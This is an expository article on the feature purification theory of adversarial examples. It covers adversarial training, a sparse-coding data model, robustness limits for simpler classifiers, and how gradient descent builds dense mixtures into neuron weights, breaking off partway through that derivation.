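# Feature purification: how adversarial training removes dense mixtures from learned features

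## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the claim of the theory

Feature purification is a theory of why neural networks that classify ordinary inputs well fail on inputs that someone has altered very slightly, and of what changes inside a network when adversarial training makes it resist such alterations. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Microsoft Research and Yuanzhi Li of Carnegie Mellon University proposed it in *Feature Purification* (2020). In their account, ordinary training leaves a small flaw in the features a network learns. The flaw hardly matters on natural inputs, but an attacker can exploit it, and adversarial training works largely by removing it.

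The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In a plain-language account of the theory, Microsoft Research describes a panda photograph that a network identifies as a papillon dog after a small, specially crafted change that looks like random noise.

### Networks, features and attacks

The proofs concern a small network with a single layer of hidden neurons between input and output. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Hidden neuron i has a weight vector w_i, also of d numbers, and computes the inner product ⟨w_i, x⟩: it multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then subtracts a threshold b_i and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). In its general form the output is a weighted sum over the hidden neurons:

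f(x) = Σ_i a_i · ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ − b_i)

For a task with two classes, the sign of f(x) gives the predicted label. The function f is usually called a two-layer ReLU network because it has a hidden layer and an output layer.

Among inputs of equal length, a neuron responds most strongly to the one that points along its weight vector. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore treat the hidden weights as the network's features. For example, weights that point along the pattern of a car are a car feature.

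An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input and may choose any δ up to a fixed radius τ. The size of δ is commonly measured by either its ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, or its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.3 and ℓ2 length 8.4. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the radius has to stay modest, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving no classifier able to tell what it showed.

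Small changes to an input can do damage because their effects add up. If an attacker shifts every coordinate of x by τ in the direction of its weight's sign, the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ increases by τ times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of coordinates, that sum can be large even when every weight is tiny.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation on a large network, so researchers run a particular attack and count the survivors. The standard attacks start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and compute its gradient g with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step of full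 size along it:

- δ = τ · g / ‖g‖ for an ℓ2 radius, where ‖g‖ is the length of g
- δ = τ · sign(g) for an ℓ∞ radius

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and pulls the result back inside the allowed radius whenever a step leaves it.

Any attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value and depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

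### Training against an attack

Clean training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower the average loss on unperturbed examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with a nested one. For each example, find the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible, then choose the weights θ that make the average of these worst cases as small as possible:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

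Adversarial training approximates this with a loop:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Attack each one, with FGM or PGD, using the network as it now stands.
3. Take a gradient step on the weights, with the perturbed inputs in place of the originals and the correct labels unchanged.
4. Repeat, with fresh attacks against the updated network.

The second step has to run again every time, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may be harmless to the new ones. Mądry and colleagues justify the third step with Danskin's theorem, an optimization result by which the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They admit that the theorem's conditions fail here, since ReLU has a kink at zero and the attack finds only an approximate worst case. They rely instead on having observed that the loss still went down.

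Training against a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large radius, their networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and showed no robustness against PGD. At smaller radii, the one-step attack found much the same perturbations as PGD and worked well enough. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that FGM is a good enough attack to train with, but only in their setting.

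### The puzzle and the earlier answers

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained the same small network with and without adversarial training. Clean training gave 99.2% clean accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Adversarial training gave 98.8% clean accuracy, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. So gradient descent can find a network of this size that is both accurate and fairly robust, which raises the question of why clean training on the same digits doesn't find one.

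On CIFAR-10, robustness came with lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after clean training.

Some explanations attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space, where almost every point may lie close to a decision boundary. Others attribute them to a shortage of data, which lets a network fit statistical accidents of its training set. Both factors may well contribute, but they explain little of the difference between the fragile and robust MNIST networks, which share the same input dimension, original images and architecture.

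Researchers have also disagreed about whether the size of modern networks makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. Microsoft Research describes one view that an overcomplicated fit leaves a damaging perturbation near every example, and another that only complex networks can be robust. Some of the evidence from Mądry and colleagues favours the second view. Their smallest networks predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD, but became accurate classifiers when trained on clean examples.

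The most influential explanation of adversarial examples before feature purification came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use "feature" differently, to mean any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robustly useful if that correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust otherwise. They claim that natural data contain many useful non-robust features that people cannot see, and that clean training picks them up because it rewards only accuracy.

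In their best-known experiment, they took CIFAR-10 images, chose a random target class for each, perturbed each image slightly until a cleanly trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations might also have nudged robust features slightly towards the new labels, so in a second version each class always received the same wrong label. Any robust feature the network learned would then lower its test accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

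Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network responds to. Clean training on these images gave good robust accuracy on the original test set. They took this as a sign that vulnerability to adversarial examples is partly a property of the data.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to adversarial examples to brittle signals that the data really contain, while Allen-Zhu and Li attribute it to a flaw that builds up during training inside otherwise sound features. Ilyas and colleagues had considered something close to this second explanation. Citing Gabriel Goh, they concede that their definitions would also admit a robust feature with something brittle and useless mixed into it. They set the case aside because a new network could not have learned anything about real test images from perturbations of that kind.

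That reply probably does not carry over to feature purification. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the mixed-in part points roughly along the direction that separates the labels, so a perturbation along it carries some true information about the class. The relabelling result therefore seems compatible with both accounts. The rebuilt images are harder to reconcile with a theory that attributes the flaw to training, unless rebuilding them also removed whatever the flaw grows from. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause, and they cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no non-robust features.

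They also describe an artificial data distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Training with any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the robust one. This example reproduces the same puzzle in a simple setting, but it does not explain how the weights of the two classifiers differ in a neural network, or how gradient descent gets from one to the other.

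### The principle

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the two networks have nearly the same features. In their account, adversarial training mostly corrects a small part of each feature that clean training has already found, rather than learning new robust features or discarding old fragile ones.

The paper's schematic example is a neuron that detects cars. In it, each input combines a few directions from a large dictionary M_1 ... M_d, with one direction for "car" and others for everything else an image may contain. The ideal car neuron has weights along M_car alone, which makes it a pure feature. After clean training, the neuron has learned "car" plus a little of almost everything else. This added part is called the dense mixture because it includes nearly every direction, each with only a tiny share.

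Some invented numbers help here. Let there be a million directions, and let an input contain 100 of them at strength 0.1 each, so that its length is 1. Let the neuron's weights be

w = M_car + 0.0005 · (the sum of all the other directions)

On a picture with a car in it, the car part contributes 0.1 to the inner product. The mixture contributes at most about 0.005, because only 99 other directions are present. The mixture therefore barely changes the inner product on natural inputs, so clean training creates little pressure to remove it.

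An attacker can add a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.05 spread evenly over the other directions. Each of these million directions changes by only 0.00005, but together they move the inner product by 0.025, a quarter of the car signal. A perturbation of the same length along the car direction would move this neuron by 0.05 but leave the other neurons almost unchanged. The mixtures in different neurons point in roughly the same direction, so one perturbation along them shifts all the affected neurons together, and the shifts add up in the output. Without the mixtures, the attacker has to target the active features separately, within the same total length.

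Later papers tend to state the idea more coarsely. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), a theoretical paper on why robustness carries over from a pre-trained network to later tasks, says that each node learns a mixture of features in clean training and only one or a few in adversarial training. This fairly describes the direction of change, but omits that the car neuron already responded mostly to the car feature after clean training.

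Allen-Zhu and Li claim more for the principle in one version of their abstract than in another. In the arXiv version, they call the build-up of dense mixtures "one of the causes" of adversarial examples, and the removal of these mixtures one of the goals of adversarial training. In the version on Microsoft's website, they write that adversarial examples "are due to" the mixtures. The arXiv wording is the fairer basis for judging their claim, since the stronger wording would rule out every other cause, and they don't argue for that in either abstract.

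A seminar talk on 16 March 2020 presented the work under the title *Feature purification* (2020). The paper went up on arXiv on 20 May 2020, and two revisions polished the writing and the experiments. The conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2021), is in the proceedings of FOCS 2021, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which met in February 2022. A fourth arXiv version in June 2022 added experiments in which low-rank updates to the weights, which change them in only a few directions, were enough for adversarial training.

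The paper supports the principle with experiments on CIFAR-10 and a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks that start from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training produces a network vulnerable to small perturbations of some radius, while adversarial training produces one robust to every perturbation of the same radius, even when the training attack is FGM. They also prove that simpler models, including linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's neural tangent kernel, cannot be robust at that radius however they are trained. The neural tangent kernel is a linearized version of the network in which the hidden features stay at their random starting values.

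The theorem applies to synthetic inputs that follow a sparse-coding model, in which each input combines a few dictionary directions, as in the car example. Natural images have much more structure. According to Microsoft Research, the researchers consider their finding very provisional and acknowledge that the mixtures in networks trained on real images may have structure besides density.

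## The sparse-coding data model and which classifiers can be robust on it

The sparse-coding model behind the theorems in *Feature Purification* comes from neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that early studies proposed that brains represent information with sparse, interpretable basis signals. When researchers decomposed natural images this way, the signals matched cell activity in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. *Representation Learning* (2019), a review of such statistical models, shows that a dictionary learned from small patches of ten photographs of trees, rocks and mountains has elements that look like edges and bars.

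Allen-Zhu and Li fix a dictionary, generate inputs from it, and study what a network learns from those inputs, whereas work on sparse coding usually starts from images and looks for a dictionary. Because they know the dictionary in advance, they can measure exactly how far a learned feature is from pure and work out how robust a given classifier could possibly be.

### Inputs and labels

Each input has the form

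x = Mz + ξ

Here M is a d × d matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions M_1 ... M_d. The hidden vector z holds one coefficient for each direction, so Mz is the sum z_1·M_1 + ... + z_d·M_d. The last term, ξ, is noise. The network receives only x as input.

The correct label depends on z alone:

y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩) = sign(w*_1·z_1 + ... + w*_d·z_d)

The fixed vector w* gives the effect of each direction on the label. If w*_i is positive, a positive coefficient z_i pushes the label towards +1 and a negative one pushes it towards −1.

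The assumptions about z describe what happens as d grows, using standard asymptotic notation. Θ(1/d) means between two fixed positive multiples of 1/d, O(1/d) means at most a fixed multiple, and Ω(1/d) means at least a fixed positive multiple. The term o(1) means a quantity that shrinks to zero. A second parameter, k, sets how sparse the inputs are.

- The coefficients z_1 ... z_d are independent, and each is symmetric, meaning that it takes any value as often as the negative of that value.
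- Each |z_i| is either 0 or between 1/√k and 1.
- The average of z_i² is Θ(1/d).
- |z_i| equals 1 with probability Ω(1/d).
- |z_i| is Θ(1/√k) with probability Ω(k/d).

In addition, k is at most d^0.499, which is just under √d, and every |w*_i| is Θ(1).

For example, all five conditions hold if z_i is ±1 with total probability 1/(2d), ±1/√k with total probability k/(2d), and 0 otherwise. The two non-zero cases each contribute 1/(2d) to the average of z_i², so the average is 1/d. A typical input then has about k/2 coefficients of size 1/√k, and roughly 40% of inputs also have at least one coefficient of size 1. The conditions also allow sizes in between.

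A non-zero coefficient has a square of at least 1/k, while the average square is only of order 1/d, so a coefficient is non-zero with probability at most O(k/d). The last condition in the list gives a matching lower bound. In nearly every input, therefore, Θ(k) of the d directions are active, meaning their coefficients are non-zero.

### What the conditions do, and where photographs depart from them

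The condition on the average of z_i² keeps the length of Mz near 1 however large d becomes. It also keeps the typical size of ⟨w*, z⟩ near 1, because its variance is the sum over i of w*_i² times the average of z_i². An attacker has to overcome a quantity of about this size to change the label.

Because the coefficients are independent, the many small contributions to a neuron's inner product form a sum of independent terms, which is usually close to its average. Symmetry makes most of those terms cancel in the average gradient along a single direction M_j. Photographs satisfy neither condition. An edge in one place usually continues next to it, and wheels tend to appear with the rest of a car, so real coefficients occur in groups. The symmetry condition is even stranger, because reversing the sign of every coefficient turns an image into something like its photographic negative, which in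 the model is as common as the original and has the opposite label.

Every non-zero coefficient has size at least 1/√k, which leaves a gap between directions that are absent and directions that are present. The proofs use this gap to show that a neuron devoted to M_j responds whenever M_j appears in the input. If the neuron's weight along M_j is at least 2√k times its threshold b, even the smallest non-zero coefficient moves the inner product by at least 2b, which is enough to activate the neuron. Natural images have no such gap because many of their coefficients are small but non-zero, so a threshold high enough to block an attacker's small changes would also discard real detail.

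Full-strength coefficients matter most at the start of training, when a neuron's weight along M_j barely exceeds its threshold and only a coefficient of size 1 reliably activates the neuron. Such coefficients are rare, but each one is comparable to the sum of all the others, so it strongly affects the label. Together they give the neuron a push of order 1/d along M_j, and the proof needs only that the weaker coefficients do not cancel it. This condition seems comparatively mild for images, where a few strong edges can dominate a patch.

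Because of the many weak coefficients, the network keeps making errors it can learn from during training. Allen-Zhu and Li randomly redraw the signs of some of an input's weak coefficients. Each sign change barely affects the network's output, but together they flip the correct label in a noticeable share of cases, because ⟨w*, z⟩ is often near zero. The network must therefore be wrong or unsure on some of these inputs, so the average loss gradient can't shrink quickly. The weights keep moving, which allows a mixture to build up. This effect would weaken if the network could fit its finite training set almost perfectly, as networks trained on photographs often can.

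Keeping k below about √d limits interference between directions. After clean training, a neuron devoted to one direction also has a weight of order k/d on each of the others. About k neurons are active on a typical input, so one direction's coefficient can change the output by about k · k/d = k²/d through neurons devoted to other directions. This change is small only if k is below √d.

Some evidence supports strong sparsity in natural images. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) reports that, for dictionaries learned from patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the average number of active elements stayed nearly constant as the dictionary grew, so the active share fell. However, the experiment kept the patch size fixed, while in the theory the input grows with the dictionary.

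Requiring every |w*_i| to be Θ(1) gives all directions roughly equal influence on the label. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the theorems extend to other choices of w*, but with more complicated notation. That extension would not make the model fit photographs. Most of what a photograph contains has little bearing on whether it shows a car, and recognizing a car depends on how the parts fit together as well as on which parts are present.

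The dictionary is the model's clearest departure from practice. In the main theorems, M has exactly as many directions as the input has dimensions, and these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Without noise, the inner product ⟨M_j, x⟩ equals z_j, so a single neuron can recover a single coefficient. Sparse coding of images normally uses more directions than dimensions. The Langevin experiment started with 256 dictionary elements for 64 pixels, and the fitted model used a little more than half of those elements. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) describes the standard basis functions as neither orthogonal nor linearly independent. In such a dictionary, a neuron that points along one direction also responds to others.

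Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the orthogonal case is more principled. If the dictionary's directions overlapped, a mixture in the weights might simply reflect that overlap. When the directions are orthogonal, any mixture must have come from gradient descent. They add that the results extend easily to smaller dictionaries and to incoherent ones, whose directions are nearly orthogonal, but they state and prove the main theorems for the orthogonal case. This case isolates the effect of gradient descent, but it reveals little about how much gradient descent contributes when other causes, such as overlap, are present.

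The paper presents sparse coding only as a "bridging tool" for comparing clean and adversarial training. When the labels come from a linear classifier over well-conditioned mixtures of Gaussians, according to the paper, clean training directly reaches the best possible robust accuracy. A proof about sparse-coding inputs therefore can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of input.

### Why the model includes noise

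The noise has two parts:

ξ = ξ′ + Mξ″

The first part, ξ′, is Gaussian, with variance σ_x²/d in every coordinate. Its length is about σ_x, which can be any constant, so the noise can be longer than the signal. But its component along any one dictionary direction is only about σ_x/√d, which is far below the signal's smallest nonzero coefficient because k is much smaller than d.

The second part adds independent errors, called spikes, to individual coefficients. Spikes average zero, have an average square of at most order σ_x²/d, and never exceed 1/k^0.501. The weakest real coefficient is 1/k^0.5. Because the exponents are so close, the largest allowed spike is less than half the weakest real coefficient only when k exceeds 2^1000, so the distinction is meaningful only in the limit of large k.

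Noise makes it useful for the network to learn separate directions. Without noise, a suitably weighted sum of all the inputs would classify clean data perfectly. With enough noise, that sum also includes a small error from every direction, and the total error overwhelms the signal. A network that responds to individual directions can ignore the errors in most of them. The proof that clean training leaves the network fragile holds even without noise (ξ = 0).

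### The radius at which linear classifiers fail

Suppose someone already knows M and w*, and uses the linear classifier

f(x) = ⟨w*, Mᵀx⟩ = ⟨w*, z⟩ + ⟨Mw*, ξ⟩

Mᵀx contains the inner product of x with each dictionary direction. The label direction is the vector Mw* = w*_1·M_1 + ... + w*_d·M_d, the sum of the dictionary directions weighted by their effects on the label.

With no noise, the second term vanishes and the classifier is always right on clean inputs. An attacker can defeat it by adding a perturbation against the label direction:

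δ = −C · y · Mw* / ‖w*‖²

Because M preserves lengths and angles, this changes the output by exactly −C·y. The output typically has size about 1, so a moderately large constant C reverses its sign on most inputs. The perturbation has length C/‖w*‖. Each of the d entries of w* has size of order 1, so ‖w*‖ is of order √d, and the attack succeeds at a radius of order 1/√d.

Choosing other weights doesn't help. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary of a linear classifier ⟨v, x⟩ is |⟨v, x⟩| / ‖v‖. Under the assumptions on z, with or without the noise, the average of ⟨v, x⟩² is of order ‖v‖²/d, so the typical distance is of order 1/√d for any v. Larger weights don't increase this distance because they scale the output and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor.

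To see how small this radius is, let d = 10^6 and k = d^0.36 ≈ 145, and set all the constants hidden in the notation to 1. Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorems for this exponent. This k is below the upper limit, here about 1,000, and above the lower limit of roughly d^(1/3), here 100, which they need to prove that clean training fails. For simplicity, let every input have 145 active coefficients of size 1/√145 ≈ 0.083 with random signs, let every w*_i be 1 or −1, and leave out the noise. Each input then has length 1, and ⟨w*, z⟩ is a sum of 145 terms, each randomly 0.083 or −0.083, with a standard deviation of 1.

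A perturbation of length 0.001 along the label direction changes each of the million coefficients by one millionth. Together these changes move the linear output by 1, enough to reverse the label on about two thirds of inputs. A perturbation of length 0.003 reverses the label on almost all inputs.

Noise would make this classifier inaccurate even without an attack. With σ_x = 1, the error in its output has the same standard deviation as the signal, and the classifier is right on only about three quarters of clean inputs. With σ_x = 10, its accuracy is barely above chance.

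### How ignoring small coefficients helps

A more robust classifier discards any coefficient too small to be real:

f(x) = Σ_i w*_i · ⟨M_i, x⟩, counting only those i with |⟨M_i, x⟩| ≥ 1/(2√k)

The cut-off is halfway between 0 and the weakest nonzero coefficient. Without noise, an attacker's perturbation of ℓ2 length τ < 1/(2√k) can change each coefficient by at most τ, so absent directions stay below the cut-off and present ones stay above it. The attacker therefore can't exploit the d − k absent directions, which accounted for nearly all of the damage to the linear classifier.

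The perturbation can still shift the k or so active coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this changes the output by at most τ times the length of w* restricted to the active directions, and that length is of order √k. If τ is o(1/√k), meaning that τ√k goes to zero, the change in the output also goes to zero. The perturbation can then change the classification only of inputs with ⟨w*, z⟩ very close to zero. These make up a vanishing share of inputs, so robust accuracy is 1 − o(1).

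In the example, 1/√k is about 0.083. A perturbation of that size, spread over the active coefficients, moves the thresholded classifier's output by about 1. A perturbation of 0.001 was enough to do the same to the linear classifier, so the two radii differ by a factor of 83, or √(d/k) in general. At a radius of 0.0083, the linear classifier is wrong on practically every input. The thresholded classifier's output can move by at most 0.1, so only about a tenth of the inputs are at risk.

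It handles Gaussian noise for the same reason. With σ_x = 1, the noise is as long as the signal, but its typical component along one direction is 0.001, far below the cut-off of about 0.042. Only the noise on the 145 active coefficients reaches the output, and it changes the output by about 0.012 instead of 1.

Allen-Zhu and Li call a radius of this order information-theoretically optimal. Roughly, once the attacker can move ⟨w*, z⟩ past zero by adjusting the active coefficients, the labelling rule would assign the perturbed input to the other class, so even a classifier built with perfect knowledge of M and w* could not recover the original label.

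A two-layer ReLU network can come close to the thresholded classifier. Its target is

f(x) ≈ Σ_i w*_i · [ReLU(⟨M_i, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨M_i, x⟩ − b)]

The first ReLU responds to coefficients above b, and the second to coefficients below −b. Both output zero for coefficients in between. A linear classifier can't ignore small coefficients this way, because its response is always proportional to the coefficient.

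The match isn't exact, because each ReLU subtracts b from the coefficients it lets through. In their informal explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li set b to about 1/(2√k), which would halve the weakest coefficients but barely change the strongest, distorting the sum that determines the label. In their proofs, b ends up well below 1/√k, so the distortion is negligible for large d.

This network's hidden weights are pure features. It classifies clean inputs almost perfectly and withstands far larger perturbations than any linear classifier can. Clean training could in principle produce this network, but instead produces one that fails under smaller perturbations.

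### Polynomials and the neural tangent kernel

Linear classifiers are an easy target. Allen-Zhu and Li also consider two richer families of models: polynomials of constant degree, and the neural tangent kernel of the two-layer network. In the second, where the hidden weights w_i stay frozen, training can change only a second set of vectors v_i:

p(x) = Σ_i ⟨v_i, x⟩ · G_i(x)

The gate G_i(x) depends on whether the frozen neuron i is active on x, smoothed with a little Gaussian noise. The printed definition subtracts the gate for −w_i from the gate for w_i. That would give x and −x the same output even though they have opposite labels, so every such model would be wrong half the time even without an attack. The gradient in the paper's appendix has a plus sign instead, and the definition evidently should too.

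The lower bound applies to the simplest version of the data, with no noise and with M equal to the identity matrix, so the dictionary directions are the input coordinates. The number of neurons may be any fixed power of d. For some small constant c > 0 and k = d^c, the theorem covers ℓ∞ perturbations of radius k^−100. With high probability over the random weights, the robust error is at least (1 − o(1))/2 for every choice of the vectors v_i. A corollary gives the same bound for every polynomial of constant degree. The paper prints the condition as "k = 1/d^c", which must be a slip for d^c because it would make k less than 1.

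A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 is wrong half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer. In the limit, no model in either family has a lower error under perturbation.

The reason is that these models can't suppress small coefficients and still weight larger ones correctly. For example, cubing each coefficient before adding them up almost erases tiny values, but it also distorts the relative weights of larger ones. In the numerical example, a change of 0.001 becomes a billionth. A weak coefficient of 0.083 also shrinks, to about 0.0006, while a full-strength coefficient remains 1. One strong coefficient then counts for more than 1,700 weak ones, when it should count for about 12.

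To label inputs correctly, a classifier must respond to a coefficient nearly in proportion to its size, all the way from 1/√k to 1. To be robust, it must also have a flat response near zero. The Markov brothers' inequality limits how steep a polynomial of given degree can be if its values stay within given bounds, so a low-degree polynomial cannot bend that sharply between the two regions. Allen-Zhu and Li use the inequality to argue that such a polynomial must be close to linear. Its slope then stays nearly the same at zero, and small changes to d coordinates add up as before.

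The neural tangent kernel has gates, but they do not supply the missing threshold. Each frozen weight vector points in a random direction and mixes all the coordinates, so no gate opens or closes according to whether one particular coefficient is present. Intuitively, the sum over many such gates responds to each coefficient too smoothly to cut off the small ones. A trained network can turn a neuron towards one dictionary direction, which makes its threshold a test for that direction.

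Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes the ReLU network robust at an ℓ∞ radius of about k^−1.76. The thresholded classifier makes this plausible, because if each of about k active coefficients changes by k^−1.76, the output changes by about k^−0.76, which shrinks as k grows. The simpler models fail at a much smaller radius, so they also fail at this one.

The bound is much further from practical sizes than its wording suggests. An attacker with ℓ∞ radius k^−100 can change the linear output by about d · k^−100. A linear classifier is a polynomial of degree one, so the corollary can be true only if this quantity doesn't shrink to zero, which requires c to be at most 0.01. With a million dimensions, k could then be at most about 1.15. For k = 145, the same condition requires about 10^216 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the families separate in the limit, but not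 how they compare at the sizes in the numerical example. At those sizes, the case against simple models rests on the ℓ2 argument about linear classifiers, which does apply.

Nor does the bound show that kernel methods as such are fragile. A kernel method is a linear classifier on top of features that training doesn't change, and everything depends on which features those are. When M is the identity matrix, one can define a feature for each coordinate that equals x_i if |x_i| is at least 1/(2√k), and zero otherwise. The corresponding kernel is

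K(x, x′) = Σ_i h(x_i) · h(x′_i), where h is this cut-off function

A linear classifier on these features can be exactly the robust thresholded classifier, but building the features requires knowing the dictionary in advance, which a network has to learn from data. The result therefore applies to features frozen at random values and to low-degree polynomials, but not to a tangent kernel computed from a trained network, whose features are already more closely aligned with the dictionary.

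### Two checks on real networks

The first check concerns the thresholds. In their proofs, Allen-Zhu and Li raise every neuron's threshold by a fixed amount at each step until it reaches a set limit, instead of letting gradient descent adjust it. As training continues, fewer neurons are therefore active on any one input. They argue that this imitates what happens in practice, and their measurements show that activations in WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, become sparser during clean training on CIFAR-10.

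This makes the rising thresholds a more believable stand-in for ordinary training. It is weaker evidence for the data model, because it concerns how neurons activate rather than how images are composed. A network could develop sparse activity even on inputs that are not sparse combinations of dictionary elements.

The second check tests the images themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li took the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each filter is an 11 by 11 patch of colour weights, which the network applies at many positions in the image. They then tried to rebuild images as weighted sums of these filters, using as few as possible. The method, Lasso, chooses the coefficients u that minimize

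‖Wu − x‖² + λ · (the sum of the absolute values of u)

where the columns of W are the filters at their various positions. A larger λ forces more coefficients to zero, at the cost of a less accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions they display use on average 4.05% of the coefficients or fewer. In the more detailed comparison, they tried a range of values of λ on 100 images. Filters from clean training also allowed sparse reconstructions, though less sparse ones.

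The reconstructions support the data model's central idea, that an image can be a sum of a few elements from a large set, using elements that a network has learned. But earlier work on sparse coding had already found that natural images can be described sparsely with edges and bars, so a good result with similar filters isn't very surprising. Lasso also favors sparse solutions by design, so the 4.05% is meaningful only together with the quality of the reconstruction.

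More importantly, sparsity is only one of the conditions the theorems require. Sparse reconstructions would look much the same if coefficients came in groups, if they trailed off smoothly towards zero, or if the class depended on how elements fit together. Photographs seem to differ most from the model in these three ways. Neither check tests for the gap between zero and 1/√k, which the thresholded classifier needs to tell a real coefficient from an attacker's small change.

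## How the dense mixture builds up and why it is vulnerable

In the two-layer network, some neurons happen to start with random weights that align unusually well with one dictionary direction. By the time the loss begins to fall in clean training, these lucky neurons already point mostly along that direction, and they continue to do so for the rest of training. Allen-Zhu and Li show that gradient descent also keeps adding a little of the label direction Mw* to these neurons, and these additions become the dense mixture.

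### The push along the label direction

The network in the proofs pairs each neuron with a mirror image and fixes all the output weights at 1:

f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨w_i, x⟩ − b)]

Neuron i is active when ⟨w_i, x⟩ is above b or below −b. In the paper, each neuron's input also includes a little random noise, which smooths the gradient but doesn't affect the argument. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), and its gradient contains the factor

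ℓ′ = 1 / (1 + e^(y·f(x)))

This factor is close to 0 when the network is confidently right, 1/2 when its output is zero, and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. Leaving weight decay aside for now, a gradient step moves w_i along

−∇L = the average of [ y · ℓ′ · A_i(x) · x ]

where A_i(x) is 1 if neuron i is active on x and 0 otherwise. Each example that activates the neuron therefore pulls its weights towards x if the label is +1, and away from x if the label is −1.

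The inner product of this step with Mw* measures how far it goes along the label direction. Because the dictionary directions are orthogonal and have length 1, ⟨Mw*, Mz⟩ equals ⟨w*, z⟩. The label y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, so y·⟨w*, z⟩ = |⟨w*, z⟩|, which is never negative. Apart from a small noise term,

⟨−∇L, Mw*⟩ ≈ the average of [ ℓ′ · A_i(x) · |⟨w*, z⟩| ] ≥ 0

None of the three factors can be negative. Different examples pull the weights in opposite ways along a single dictionary direction, so their effects mostly cancel, but they all pull the same way along the label direction.

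The noise term is small because noise has little effect on whether a neuron is active. The appendix gives two bounds for it, k²/d^1.5 in the statement of the claim and k³/d² in its proof, both up to small factors. The main term is of order k/d, which is larger than either bound when k is well below √d.

Allen-Zhu and Li show that ⟨w*, z⟩ is rarely close enough to zero to make the push negligible. Otherwise, ℓ′ could be large only where ⟨w*, z⟩ is nearly zero, because inputs near the boundary between the classes are the hardest to get right. Let q be the average of ℓ′. The probability that |⟨w*, z⟩| is below 0.01·q is at most q/2, plus a term of order 1/√k. Since ℓ′ never exceeds 1, these inputs account for at most about half of q. At least about half comes from inputs where |⟨w*, z⟩| is at least 0.01·q, so the average of ℓ′·|⟨w*, z⟩| is at least about 0.005·q². q can't fall quickly, because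 the many weak coefficients keep some inputs hard to classify.

### Why the mixture has size k/d

A lucky neuron for M_j is active mainly when M_j is present, which is the case for about a fraction k/d of inputs. On those inputs, |⟨w*, z⟩| is typically about 1, so the push along Mw* is about k/d per unit of step size, ignoring ℓ′ and constants.

Weight decay works against it. The penalty in the proofs is λ(‖w_i‖²/2 + ‖w_i‖³/3) with λ only slightly above 1/d, and its gradient is λ(1 + ‖w_i‖)·w_i. Each step thus removes a share of order 1/d from every part of the weight vector. The push and the decay balance when

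(k/d) ≈ (1/d) · ⟨w_i, Mw*⟩, so ⟨w_i, Mw*⟩ ≈ k

This inner product is a sum over d directions of roughly equal influence, so the neuron's weight on each of them is about k/d.

By the same reasoning, the weight along the main feature M_j is of order 1, the size at which the decay balances a push of order 1/d. The push along any other single direction is only about k/d², because the neuron is active on a fraction k/d of inputs and a given coefficient has an average effect of about 1/d on the label. The ratio of this push to the one along M_j is again k/d.

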